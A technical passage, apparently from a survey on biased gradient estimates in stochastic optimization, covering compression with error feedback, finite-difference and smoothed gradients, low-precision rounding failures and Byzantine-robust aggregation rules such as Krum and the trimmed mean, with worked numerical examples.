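For the two data points, if 1 always comes first, a pass takes x to (1 − γ)²x − γ², and the position at the end of each pass converges to −γ/(2 − γ). If the order is random, the last term is −γ² or +γ² with equal probability, so the errors of different passes partly cancel. The table gives the long-run root-mean-square distance from the minimum at the end of a pass, for constant step sizes.

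| Order of the data | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.23 | 0.071 |
| Same order in every pass | 0.053 | 0.0050 |
| New random order in every pass | 0.017 | 0.00050 |

Dividing the step size by ten reduces the distance by a factor of about 3 for independent draws, 10 for a fixed order and 30 for reshuffling.

### Bias that fades while the variance grows

A bias that goes to zero can still do harm if it fades too slowly. Let f(x) = ln(1 + x²), whose slope is roughly 2/x far from the minimum, and suppose the descent starts at x = 10, with steps of t^(−3/4) and a bias of −t^(−1/10). The bias pushes x_t outwards fast enough that the slope always stays smaller than the bias, so x_t and the loss go to infinity even though the gradient goes to zero. Karandikar and Vidyasagar (2024), in *Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation*, point out that much of the older literature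 on fading bias simply assumed that the iterates stay bounded.

The classic case of a fading bias is the method that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1952, a year after Robbins and Monro's. It is for problems in which one can measure the function, with noise, but not its slope. Kiefer and Wolfowitz measured it at two points, c_t to the left and to the right of x_t, and divided the difference of the readings by the distance 2c_t. The bias of this estimate is of order c_t, so c_t must go to zero. But the division also magnifies the measurement noise, and the variance grows like 1/c_t². The method converges if

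Σγ_t = ∞, Σγ_t c_t < ∞ and Σγ_t²/c_t² < ∞, with c_t → 0.

Steps of 1/t with c_t = t^(−1/3) satisfy all of these conditions. If c_t shrinks as fast as t^(−1/2), the last sum is infinite because the noise grows too quickly.

Karandikar and Vidyasagar generalize these conditions by letting the bias be at most ζ_t(1 + ‖∇f(x_t)‖) and the variance at most σ_t²(1 + f(x_t) − f*), where σ_t may grow without limit. If the sums of γ_t², γ_tζ_t and γ_t²σ_t² are finite, the Robbins-Siegmund theorem shows that the loss converges with probability one. It converges to f* if the step sizes have an infinite sum and the gradient can be close to zero only where the loss is close to f*. The iterates also stay bounded if the loss tends to infinity in every direction, so boundedness no longer has to be assumed.

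Under the PL condition, they also obtain a rate. If ζ_t is of order t^(−p) and σ_t of order t^q, suitable step sizes make the excess loss fall faster than t^(−λ), with probability one, for every λ below both p and 1 − 2q. With the two-point estimate, p and q both equal the exponent s in c_t = t^(−s), so the best rate from this formula is nearly t^(−1/3), at s = 1/3.

This choice is too cautious. Karandikar and Vidyasagar bound the cross term by a multiple of γ_tζ_t, plus terms that shrink with the loss. Combining the terms as Ajalloeian and Stich do leaves γ_tζ_t² instead, which replaces p with 2p in the formula. The best exponent is then s = 1/4, and the rate improves to nearly t^(−1/2) under the same assumptions.

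A quadratic example shows the difference. Suppose one measures f(x) = x²/2 at x_t and x_t + c_t, each time with an independent error of variance 1/2. Dividing the difference by c_t gives x_t + c_t/2 plus noise of variance 1/c_t². With steps of 1/t, x_{t+1} is again minus the average of all the gradient errors so far, which here include the bias c_t/2. After a million steps, the mean squared error is about 0.0061 for c_t = t^(−1/3) and 0.0011 for c_t = t^(−1/4). The smaller spacing, t^(−1/3), makes the bias negligible but increases the noise so much that the total error is larger.

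More measurements per step reduce the bias further. Karandikar and Vidyasagar cite a scheme with k + 1 measurements whose bias is of order c_t^k, while the variance stays of order 1/c_t². Their formula gives a rate of nearly t^(−k/(k+2)), and the sharper treatment of the cross term gives nearly t^(−k/(k+1)). With three measurements (k = 2), the sharper treatment improves the rate from nearly t^(−1/2) to nearly t^(−2/3).

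Reddy and Vidyasagar (2023), in *Convergence of Momentum-Based Heavy Ball Method with Batch Updating and/or Approximate Gradients*, prove that Polyak's heavy-ball momentum method, which adds a fixed fraction of the previous step to each new one, also converges with probability one when the gradients come from such differences. Their result also covers updates that change only some of the parameters at each step. Differences can save computation in that case, because backpropagation takes almost as much computation for a few components of the gradient as for all of them.

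## Gradients biased by design, from compression to rounding

Kiefer and Wolfowitz accepted a biased estimate because they could not measure the slope. Many estimators in machine learning are biased because an unbiased one would take more communication, computation or memory. These methods introduce the bias by design, and knowing its source often shows how to remove it.

### Sending only the largest coordinates

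In parallel training, each worker normally sends its whole gradient at every step. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 4 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Top-k compression sends only the k coordinates with the largest absolute values, along with their positions, and treats the other d − k as zero. The squares it drops are the smallest ones, so their average is no larger than the average over all d coordinates. For any vector v,

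‖top_k(v) − v‖² ≤ (1 − k/d)‖v‖².

If v is the exact gradient, this is a purely relative bias with m at most 1 − k/d, so without noise the method still reaches a stationary point, in at most d/k times as many steps as gradient descent. Keeping 1 percent of the coordinates could take 100 times as many steps, which would cancel the saving in communication.

Random-k compression keeps k of the d coordinates of a vector v, chosen at random, and has a mean squared error of exactly (1 − k/d)‖v‖². Multiplying the result by d/k makes it unbiased but increases the variance. Ajalloeian and Stich point out that the biased and unbiased versions are the same method with different step sizes.

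Top-k is as bad as random-k only if all coordinates are equally large. If they are normally distributed with mean zero, the largest ones contain far more than their share of the squared length:

| Coordinates kept | Squared length kept by random-k | Squared length kept by top-k |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 93% |

*On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning* (Beznosikov, Horváth and colleagues, 2020) makes the same comparison for gradients from least-squares and logistic regression problems. The five largest coordinates contained three to five times as much of the gradient's squared length as five random ones.

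Ajalloeian and Stich tested both methods on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. They trained it on the CIFAR-10 data set for 180 passes, kept 1 percent of the coordinates in each layer, and tuned the learning rate and momentum separately for each method. Top-k reached the same training error as uncompressed SGD, but more slowly. Random-k was slower still and would have needed more steps to reach that error. The bound allows a hundredfold slowdown for both methods, which overestimates the slowdown for top-k, probably because real gradients are uneven. The bound also doesn't cover momentum.

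Noise can turn the relative bias into an absolute one, because it affects which coordinates top-k selects. Suppose the true gradient is zero. The noise in the first coordinate is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 otherwise, and in the second it is 1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability. Top-1 sends the first coordinate only when it is 2, so the average message is (2/3, 0), and SGD moves away from the minimum. If the noise is symmetric, the selected values average to zero when the true gradient is zero. In Ajalloeian and Stich's least-squares experiment, which used normal noise, top-k reached the same accuracy as SGD without compression.

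### Signs, and workers that compress separately

Sign compression sends one bit per coordinate, its sign. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, show that it can fail on a least-squares problem with two parameters. In one version of their example, the loss is ⟨a_1, x⟩² + ⟨a_2, x⟩² with

a_1 = (1.5, −0.5) and a_2 = (−0.5, 1.5).

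The gradient on each example is a multiple of a_1 or a_2, so its two coordinates have opposite signs unless it is zero. Each step then raises one parameter and lowers the other by the same amount. Starting from (1, 1), SGD with signs therefore stays on the line x_1 + x_2 = 2 for any choice of step sizes and never reaches the minimum at (0, 0). At (1, 1), adding the gradients of both examples before taking signs would give (+, +), and the step would lower both parameters toward the minimum.

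The same problem arises when each worker compresses its own gradient before averaging. Beznosikov and colleagues give an example with three workers whose losses are

f_i(x) = ⟨a_i, x⟩² + ‖x‖²/4,

where a_1 = (−3, 2, 2), a_2 = (2, −3, 2) and a_3 = (2, 2, −3). At x = (s, s, s), with s > 0, the first worker's gradient is (s/2)·(−11, 9, 9), and the others have the −11 in second or third place. The average gradient is (7s/6)·(1, 1, 1), which is positive in every coordinate. But under top-1 compression each worker sends only its −11, and the average message is −(11s/6)·(1, 1, 1). Every step multiplies x by 1 + 11γ/6. With γ = 0.1, x grows by a factor of about 20 million in 100 steps, and a smaller step size only slows the growth.

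Each worker's bias is shorter than its gradient, so gradient descent with top-1 would work for any of them alone. However, the bias of the average is about 2.6 times as long as the average gradient and points against it. Beznosikov and colleagues also describe workers that get stuck at the starting point. If their gradients are (1, 4), (−1, −2) and (1, −2), top-1 sends only the second coordinates, which sum to zero, even though the full gradients sum to (1, 0).

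Unbiased random-k avoids both failures. Its compression errors have mean zero, so they only add noise, and they partly cancel if the workers choose their coordinates independently.

### Error feedback

Error feedback removes the bias of top-k without giving up its selection of the largest coordinates. Each worker remembers what it has not sent and adds it to the next message. The idea comes from a 2014 method by Frank Seide and colleagues that sends one bit per coordinate. For a single worker and a compressor C, start with e_0 = 0 and repeat:

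1. Add the remainder to the new step: p_t = γg_t + e_t.
2. Compress and send: s_t = C(p_t).
3. Update the parameters: x_{t+1} = x_t − s_t.
4. Keep the rest: e_{t+1} = p_t − s_t.

Suppose the gradient stays at (1, 0.6), the step size is 1 and C is top-1.

| Step | To send | Sent | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.6) |
| 2 | (1, 1.2) | (0, 1.2) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 0.6) | (2, 0) | (0, 0.6) |

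Plain top-1 would send (1, 0) at every step and never change the second parameter. With error feedback, the worker accumulates the unsent second coordinate and sends it once it is the largest. After three steps, the worker has sent (3, 1.2) of the total (3, 1.8) and still holds the remaining (0, 0.6).

To see why this works in general, subtract the remainder from the parameters and follow x̃_t = x_t − e_t. Then

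x̃_{t+1} = x_t − s_t − (p_t − s_t) = x_t − p_t = x̃_t − γg_t.

The compressor no longer appears in the update, so this corrected sequence follows plain SGD, except that g_t is estimated at x_t instead of x̃_t. By smoothness, the true gradients at the two points differ by at most L‖e_t‖. Error feedback thus turns the compression error into a delay like that of stale gradients.

The remainder must stay small for this to help. Suppose C always keeps at least a share ω of the squared length, which for top-k is k/d, and E‖g_t‖² is at most G². Karimireddy and colleagues show that

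E‖e_t‖² ≤ 4(1 − ω)γ²G²/ω²,

because each compression removes a fixed share of whatever has accumulated. Applying the descent inequality to x̃_t then gives

(1/T) Σ E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(γT) + γLG² + 4γ²L²G²(1 − ω)/ω².

The first two terms are the bound for plain SGD with G² in place of σ². Compression affects only the last term, which is proportional to γ². With step sizes proportional to 1/√T, that term falls like 1/T while the others fall like 1/√T, so compression does not change the rate for large T.

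Ignoring constants, the last term drops below the others only after about 1/ω⁴ steps. (Karimireddy and colleagues write 1/ω², but their bound gives the fourth power.) If top-k keeps 1 percent of the coordinates, ω is 0.01 in the worst case, and this takes about 100 million steps. For normally distributed coordinates, ω is about 0.084, and it takes about 20,000. In image classification experiments, Karimireddy and colleagues combined error feedback with signs scaled by the average absolute value of the coordinates. The method matched SGD on training and test data with about 64 times less communication.

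When there are several workers, each worker keeps its own remainder. In the example with three workers, if γ is small, the first worker has about (γs/2)·(−11, 18, 18) to send at the second step. It sends one of the 18s, which moves x back towards the minimum. Beznosikov and colleagues proved that this method converges at a rate of 1/T for smooth, strongly convex losses. In their bound, the contribution of gradient noise does not shrink as the number of workers grows, so the theorem does not show a linear speed-up. When they trained an image network on four workers with top-5, leaving out error feedback made the results much worse.

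### EF21 and later versions

If the workers have different data, their own gradients don't vanish at the minimum of the average loss. Each of them keeps compressing a large vector there, so the compression error does not vanish either. Richtárik, Sokolov and Fatkhullin (2021), in *EF21*, avoid this by compressing changes. Worker i and the server both store an estimate h_i of the worker's gradient. At each new point x, the worker sends only the compressed difference, and both update the estimate:

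h_i ← h_i + C(∇f_i(x) − h_i).

The server then moves x against the average of the h_i. With a constant gradient of (1, 0.6) and top-1 compression, the first message is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 0.6). The estimate is then exact. As x settles, the gradients change less, and the compression error goes to zero.

For smooth non-convex losses and exact gradients, the average squared gradient norm under EF21 falls at a rate of 1/T, as in gradient descent. The best earlier guarantee for error feedback was a rate of T^(−2/3), which required bounded gradients. Ignoring constants, reducing the squared gradient norm to 0.0001 takes 10,000 steps at the new rate and a million at the old one. Under the PL condition, EF21 reduces the error by a constant factor per step.

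Noisy gradients bring the difficulty back, because successive gradient estimates differ even when x barely moves. *EF21 with Bells & Whistles* (Fatkhullin, Sokolov and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to stochastic gradients, variance reduction and momentum. It also covers rounds in which only some workers take part, and compression of the server's replies. *Communication-Efficient Gluon in Federated Learning* (2026) combines the original form of error feedback with the Gluon optimizer. In this method, workers occasionally send an uncompressed vector, which resets the remainder to zero.

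None of these rates shows that compression reduces total communication, since sending fewer coordinates per message may require more messages. *Error Feedback Shines when Features are Rare* (2023) gave the first proof that error feedback can reduce it. EF21 with top-k needs less total communication than uncompressed gradient descent if each feature occurs in the data of only a few workers. When all workers have the same data, EF21 cannot do well in theory, and the paper conjectures that its good results in practice depend on a favorable kind of heterogeneity.

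*Error Feedback Reloaded* (Richtárik, Gasanov and Burlachenko, 2024) improved the guarantee when some workers' losses are much less smooth than others. The old bound depended on the quadratic mean of the workers' smoothness constants, and the new one depends on their arithmetic mean. If 99 workers have a constant of 1 and one has a constant of 100, the quadratic mean is about 10 and the arithmetic mean is about 2.

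### Gradients from function values

When a program can evaluate the loss but not its gradient, measuring a separate difference for each parameter takes at least d + 1 evaluations. Gaussian smoothing takes only two. It draws a random direction u from the standard normal distribution in d dimensions and uses

g(x) = ((f(x + τu) − f(x))/τ) · u,

where τ is the smoothing width. If f is linear near x, the fraction is the slope along u, and averaging over all directions gives the exact gradient. Curvature adds an error. Ajalloeian and Stich quote these bounds, due to Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny:

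‖E[g(x)] − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ τ²L²(d + 3)³/4,

E‖g(x)‖² ≤ 3τ²L²(d + 4)³ + 4(d + 4)‖E[g(x)]‖².

The bias is absolute and goes to zero with τ. Because a single direction contains little information about a gradient in d dimensions, the variance is still d + 1 times the squared gradient norm as τ goes to zero. The method therefore needs on the order of d times as many steps as gradient descent.

For f(x) = x²/2 the estimate is xu² + τu³/2, which has mean exactly x and variance 2x² + 15τ²/4. The width τ therefore affects only the variance, and this holds for every quadratic loss. Ajalloeian and Stich measured the error floor of this estimator on a least-squares problem and found that it grew like τ², as their combined bound for bias and variance predicts. Since that loss is quadratic, the floor must have come entirely from the variance, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction for bias.

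A very small τ magnifies rounding errors. With L = 1 and d = 1,000, the bound guarantees a bias of at most 0.1 only if τ is about 0.000006 or less. If the loss is slightly above 1, storing it as a 32-bit number causes an error of up to 0.00000006. Dividing the difference of two such values by τ and multiplying by u, whose length is about 32, can turn their rounding errors into a gradient error of about 0.6.

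The average of g(x) is the gradient of a smoothed loss, f_τ(x) = E[f(x + τu)], which averages f over a neighborhood of x. SGD with this estimator is therefore unbiased SGD on a slightly different loss. If f is convex, f_τ is convex too, so the iterates cannot diverge as they did on the Huber loss with a constant bias. Zeng, Lei and Ying (2026), in *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, use the same idea for problems that minimize over some variables and maximize over others, with a separate smoothed loss for each group. They show that, with a suitable smoothing width, the usual bounds on the gap between training and test performance still hold.

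### An average inside another function

Some losses apply a nonlinear function to an average that one can only sample. Let z be random with mean 1 and variance 1, and let

f(x) = (E[xz − 1])²/2 = (x − 1)²/2.

The gradient is E[xz − 1]·E[z]. A natural estimate replaces both expectations with averages over the same N samples. If z̄ is the sample mean, the estimate is (xz̄ − 1)z̄. Since the mean of z̄² is 1 + 1/N, its expected value is x(1 + 1/N) − 1, which is zero at

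x = N/(N + 1).

SGD settles around 0.5 with one sample per step, 0.91 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. The bias at the true minimum is 1/N, so more samples reduce it but don't eliminate it. Using separate samples for the two averages makes this estimate unbiased, because the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. This fix fails for some nonlinear functions, such as the logarithm.

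Variational autoencoders learn to generate data from hidden variables, and their exact objective contains the logarithm of an average over all values of those variables. The importance-weighted autoencoder replaces this average with one over k weighted samples, which introduces a bias of order 1/k.

Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, calculated how quickly such a bias has to shrink. They study Adagrad and RMSProp, which, like Adam, scale each parameter's step by the size of past gradients. For smooth non-convex losses with bounded gradient estimates, the expected squared gradient norm at a randomly chosen iterate is of order

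log(T)/√T + b_T,

where b_T is the contribution of the bias. If the bias at step t is at most of order t^(−1/4), b_T is no larger than the first term, and the rate is the same as without bias. Such a slow decrease is enough because the bias enters the bound through its square, which falls like 1/√t.

For a bias of order 1/k, about t^(1/4) samples at step t are enough. This means 10 samples at step 10,000 and 32 at step one million, or about 25 million samples over a million steps. Surendran and colleagues trained importance-weighted autoencoders on CIFAR-10 with t^(1/8), t^(1/4) and t^(1/2) samples. More samples gave faster convergence per step, up to a point. With Adagrad, t^(1/4) converged fastest in computing time. Training often converged faster than the bound, so the exponent is a reasonable but imprecise guide.

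Graph networks have a similar bias. The output for one node depends on its neighbors, their neighbors and so on, so the exact gradient for a single node may involve most of the graph. Sampling a fixed number of nodes in each layer takes less computation, but the nonlinear functions between layers then make the gradient biased. Chen and Luss (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators*, analyze such methods assuming that the estimate is consistent, meaning it converges in probability to the true gradient as the number of samples grows. Consistency alone does not make the bias small. For example, an estimator of zero that equals N with probability 1/N and 0 otherwise is consistent, but its mean, and therefore its bias, is 1 for every N.

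Chen and Luss therefore also assume that large errors become exponentially unlikely as the sample grows. With high probability, SGD then has the usual rates, such as 1/T for strongly convex losses. However, the theorem for strongly convex losses needs every gradient estimate in the run to have a relative error of order 1/T. For ordinary averages, this takes about T² samples per step, so a run of 1,000 steps needs about a million at each step. For most graphs, computing the exact gradient would take less computation. The theorem needs so many samples because its proof limits the whole error, including the noise, which SGD can average out over many steps. Surendran and colleagues bound bias and noise separately, so only the bias has to shrink.

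### Accepting bias to reduce variance

The mean squared error of a gradient estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, so a biased estimate can have a smaller error than an unbiased one. SPIDER, the method behind the ε^−3 rate, uses such an estimate. At each step, it adds a change to its previous estimate v_{t−1} to get v_t. Given the past, this change is correct on average, but the error in v_{t−1} remains, so the bias of v_t is exactly v_{t−1} − ∇f(x_{t−1}) until the next fresh gradient estimate removes it.

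For a training set of n examples, SAG and SAGA use memory instead. They store the latest gradient computed for each example. At each step they recompute one of them and add a multiple of the change to the average of the stored gradients:

(1/θ)(new gradient − old gradient) + average of the stored gradients.

SAGA uses θ = 1, which makes the estimate unbiased. SAG uses θ = n, which gives the random change much less influence. This reduces the variance but biases the estimate towards old gradients. The bias fades as the iterates converge and the stored gradients become accurate. *On Biased Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (Driggs, Liang and Schönlieb, 2020) analyzes the whole family. In its experiments, the best values of θ were larger than 1 but far below n.

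For non-convex losses, the guarantee from Driggs and colleagues depends on the bias only through the mean squared error, so accepting more bias improves the guarantee whenever it lowers that error. SPIDER's estimator, which they study under the name SARAH, needs on the order of √n/ε² gradient evaluations to reach a gradient norm of ε, compared with n^(2/3)/ε² for the best bounds they cite for unbiased methods with stored gradients. For a million examples, the two differ by a factor of 10. They also propose SARGE, a variant with the same order of complexity that never computes a full gradient but must store a vector for every example.

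A small mean squared error is not enough by itself. Suppose the gradient norm is 0.1 and σ = 1. Multiplying an unbiased estimate by 0.01 lowers its mean squared error from 1 to about 0.01, but the result is SGD with a step size 100 times smaller. The theorem excludes this trick by requiring the error to vanish when the iterates stop moving.

Bias is harder to handle for convex losses because the usual proof tracks the distance from the iterate x_t to a minimizer x*. The bias enters through its inner product with x_t − x*, which can be large when x_t is far from x*. Driggs and colleagues control this term using the specific form of each method's bias.

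### Updates too small to survive rounding

Low-precision number formats save memory and time, but they round coarsely. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with 7 bits for the fraction, the next number above 1 is 1 + 1/128, or about 1.0078. If a weight is 1 and an update adds 0.001, rounding to the nearest bfloat16 number gives 1 again. A thousand such updates should raise the weight to 2, but they leave it at 1.

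The rounding error cancels the update completely, so this is a relative bias with m = 1, the value at which the guarantees fail. With a step size of 0.001, a gradient must exceed about 3.9 in absolute value to raise a weight that equals 1. A smaller step size, which usually reduces the effect of noise, makes this bias worse.

Stochastic rounding removes the bias. If z lies between the neighboring numbers a and b, it rounds up to b with probability

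(z − a)/(b − a)

and down to a otherwise, which makes the expected result exactly z. The weight of 1 plus 0.001 moves up to 1.0078 with probability 0.001·128 = 0.128. After a thousand updates its expected value is 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Another remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision and add the updates there. The extra digits then play the same role as the remainder in error feedback. *Clean* (2026) uses stochastic rounding for optimizer states in 8-bit integers, where rounding to nearest would swallow small updates in the same way.

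An implementation can bring the bias back. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) warns that simple schemes with few random bits may be biased. Three bits, for instance, allow only probabilities that are multiples of 1/8. An update of 0.0001 should move the weight with probability 0.0128, but if the hardware rounds that probability down to a multiple of 1/8, it becomes 0 and the weight never moves.

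Generating good random numbers also takes time. *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness* (2026) reports that drawing a random number for every gradient element can make 8-bit training slower than bfloat16. Sharing one random threshold among all the elements for a token is faster, but it creates a common offset that passes backward through the network and worsens training. Subtracting the mean rounding error where it arises returned validation loss to the level achieved with independent rounding.

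Even ideal stochastic rounding adds noise. Removing one bit of precision doubles the spacing between numbers and quadruples the variance of the rounding error. *Training with Fewer Bits* finds that doubling the batch size roughly makes up for this in practice.

The experiments in *Training with Fewer Bits* (2025) covered image classification and fine-tuning of language models. If a larger batch averages out both sampling noise and rounding noise, doubling the batch size is enough to offset the cut in precision, as long as rounding caused at most a third of the variance before the cut.

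Because of this noise, training in 4-bit formats usually combines both kinds of rounding. The UE5M3 method applies stochastic rounding only to the gradients that flow backward through the network, and rounds weights and activations to the nearest value. The survey *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (2026) cites similar advice from NVIDIA. It adds that stochastic rounding helps less once the gradients are small compared with the rounding noise, and that switching to higher precision near the end of training may then help.

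With Muon, unbiased rounding can do worse than biased rounding. *MuonQ* (2026) stores the optimizer's state in 4 bits. On a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, stochastic rounding, which is unbiased, gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 42.99, compared with 40.93 for rounding to nearest, which is biased. The paper attributes this to Muon keeping only the direction of the update and not its size, so that random errors in the state do not cancel over time. This fits the earlier examples, in which an unbiased estimate became biased after a nonlinear transformation.

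### Rounding errors that made training fail

Rounding to nearest is roughly unbiased when the digits it removes are random. But if the same kind of sum keeps recurring, the errors can all have the same sign. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced a well-known training failure to this effect. For more than two years, users had reported that GPT-2 models trained in bfloat16 with flash attention, a memory-saving way to compute attention, could run normally for several thousand steps before the loss exploded.

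Qiu and Yao reproduced the failure with a 12-layer model, then replayed the same data in the same order while changing one part of the computation at a time. Processing the attention matrix in one piece instead of in blocks did not help, but replacing flash attention with standard attention in only the second layer did. Computing that layer's attention output in 32-bit precision also helped, even when they did so for only six of its twelve attention heads.

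The backward pass uses this output to compute one number per token, and the rounding error in that number carries over to the gradient of the attention weights. The total gradient error is a sum over tokens of terms c·R, where c is the error in the token's number and R is a matrix that depends on the token's data. These terms would largely cancel if the signs of c were random. But in the 100 steps Qiu and Yao examined before the failure, the errors c repeatedly added up to a positive number, and the matrices R were very similar across tokens and steps. Qiu and Yao traced the positive sign to biased rounding in the bfloat16 additions that produce the attention output.

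The errors therefore pushed the weights in nearly the same direction at every step, and the weights and activations grew abnormally large until training broke down. This failure is closer to the runaway on the Huber loss than to an error floor. It shows that the average size of a rounding error is a poor predictor of the harm it can do.

Qiu and Yao reduced the rounding bias with a small change to the flash attention computation. The remaining errors could then cancel over time, and training stayed stable without going back to standard attention or 32-bit precision.

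## Wrong gradients from faulty or adversarial workers

In parallel training, a broken machine, a software bug or an attacker can make a worker send a vector that has nothing to do with the gradient. Suppose ten workers estimate a slope of 1. Nine of them send 1, and the tenth sends −100. The average is

(9·1 − 100)/10 = −9.1,

so SGD takes a step nine times too long in the wrong direction. The median of the ten numbers is still 1.

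A Byzantine worker is one that may send any vector. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Theorems usually assume the worst case, in which the Byzantine workers know everything the honest ones send and coordinate their messages. The goal is to minimize f, the average loss of the honest workers only. Below, δ is the fraction of the N workers that are Byzantine, and q = δN is their number.

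### Why no weighted average is safe

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine worker can take over any linear rule. Suppose the server computes λ_1v_1 + … + λ_Nv_N from the workers' vectors v_i, with fixed nonzero weights. If the last worker wants the result to be U, it sends

v_N = (U − λ_1v_1 − … − λ_{N−1}v_{N−1})/λ_N.

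In the example, sending −19 would make the average −1. Giving the faulty worker a weight of zero would solve the problem, but the faulty worker's identity is unknown to the server.

Another rule chooses the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but it works against only one Byzantine worker, not two. Suppose five honest workers send 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, and two Byzantine workers send −100 and −15.8. The −100 pulls the average of all seven numbers down to −15.8, which is exactly what the other Byzantine worker sent. The rule chooses −15.8 because the average minimizes the sum of squared distances.

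### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, avoids this by ignoring distant vectors:

1. For each vector, find the N − q − 2 vectors closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to these neighbors. The sum is the vector's score.
3. Use the vector with the lowest score as the update.

With seven workers and q = 2, each vector has three neighbors. The vector 0.9 has the lowest score, 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.19, while −15.8 has a score of about 830. A Byzantine vector can still be selected, but only if its score is no higher than that of every honest vector. Some of its neighbors must be honest, and with a score that low it cannot be far from them.

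*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyzes two rules that treat each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the workers' values in each coordinate. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes the smallest and largest fraction β of the values and averages the rest. In the example, trimming two values at each end leaves 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0.

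| Rule | Result in the example | Byzantine workers tolerated | Operations per step, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −15.8 | None | dN |
| Krum | 0.9 | Fewer than N/2 − 1 | dN² |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.9 | Fewer than N/2 | dN |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.83 | Up to βN, with β < 1/2 | dN log N |

The average of the honest values is 1.04, so all three robust rules are slightly off. In several dimensions, the coordinate-wise median can also return a vector unlike any that a worker sent. If three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is zero and SGD does not move.

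Krum's guarantee requires the gradient to be large compared with the noise. With ten workers, one of them Byzantine, the gradient norm must exceed about 4.8 times the standard deviation of an honest worker's estimate. If the standard deviation for a single example is 1 and the gradient norm is 0.1, each worker would have to average about 2,300 examples per step. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, each would have to average about 43,000. The guarantee no longer applies close to a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes. Krum also returns only one worker's vector, so it loses most of the noise reduction that parallel training is meant to provide.

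The other two rules keep some of that benefit. Yin and colleagues study workers that each hold n examples and compute exact gradients on them. For strongly convex losses, they show that no method can guarantee an error below the order of

(1/√n)·(δ + 1/√N).

The trimmed mean achieves this order, and the median adds a term of order 1/n. Ignoring constants, 100 workers with 10,000 examples each have an error of 0.001 if all are honest and 0.002 if 10% are Byzantine. With 10,000 workers, these errors fall to 0.0001 and 0.0011. Once N exceeds about 1/δ², adding workers hardly helps.

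These rates leave out the dimension d and require gradients without very heavy tails. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, assuming only that the noise has bounded variance in every direction, both coordinate-wise rules can have errors √d times larger than the best possible, because small errors in many coordinates add up to a large total error. With a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000. More elaborate estimators avoid this factor, but many take too much computation for large models.

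### Why the honest workers must be a majority

If half of the workers are Byzantine, no rule can work. Suppose five of ten workers send the gradients of (x − 1)²/2 and the other five send those of (x + 1)²/2. The true minimum is at 1 if the first five are honest and at −1 if the others are. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so its answer is wrong by at least 1 in one of them. Moving the minima further apart makes this error arbitrarily large.

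The problem is trivial if more than half of the workers are honest and the honest workers all compute exact gradients on the same data. They all send the same vector, so the server uses the vector sent by the majority. The difficulties below arise because honest workers send different vectors, due to noise or different data.

### Errors when every worker is honest

The median of the workers' gradients can be wrong even when no worker is Byzantine. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of gradient estimates with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, which have a mean of 1.5 but a median of about 1.26. As the number of workers grows, the median of their estimates approaches 1.26 rather than the mean. Gradient clipping with a low threshold has the same bias. If the estimates are 1 or −1 with equal probability and the number of workers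 is odd, Krum and the median always return 1 or −1, while the average approaches the true mean of zero as the number of workers grows.

Karimireddy and colleagues reproduced the problem on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, by making each digit half as frequent as the one before. Each of 16 workers used one example per step. Training with the median or the geometric median (the point with the smallest sum of distances to the workers' gradients) reached only 75 percent accuracy, the share of the two most common digits, because these rules treated gradients from the other eight digits as outliers. When all workers draw from the same data, larger batches largely solve this, because an average over many examples is distributed more symmetrically.

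### How noise hides small, consistent errors

Byzantine workers can do lasting damage without sending extreme values. Let f(x) = x²/2, and suppose the server takes the median of gradients from many workers, where the honest workers' noise is normally distributed with σ = 1. If 10 percent of the workers always send values below the honest median, the overall median shifts down by about 0.14. SGD then settles around 0.14 instead of 0, or around 0.32 if 20 percent do this. The Byzantine values only have to be below the median, so they can lie well within the range of honest estimates, where no single message looks suspicious. Averaging over time removes the honest workers' noise but not this shift, which is an absolute bias.

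Other rules have the same weakness if they consider only the current messages. Compare two situations with many workers:

- All workers are honest. Each sends x + 10 with probability 1 percent and x otherwise. The average is x + 0.1, so the minimum of the loss is at −0.1.
- Only 99 percent of the workers are honest, and they have no noise and always send x. The minimum is at 0. The others are Byzantine and send x + 10.

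In both situations, about 1 percent of the messages at each step are x + 10. The number of these messages varies randomly in the first situation, but the Byzantine workers can largely imitate that variation. A rule without memory cannot distinguish the two situations, so in one of them it will be at least 0.05 from the minimum however long it runs.

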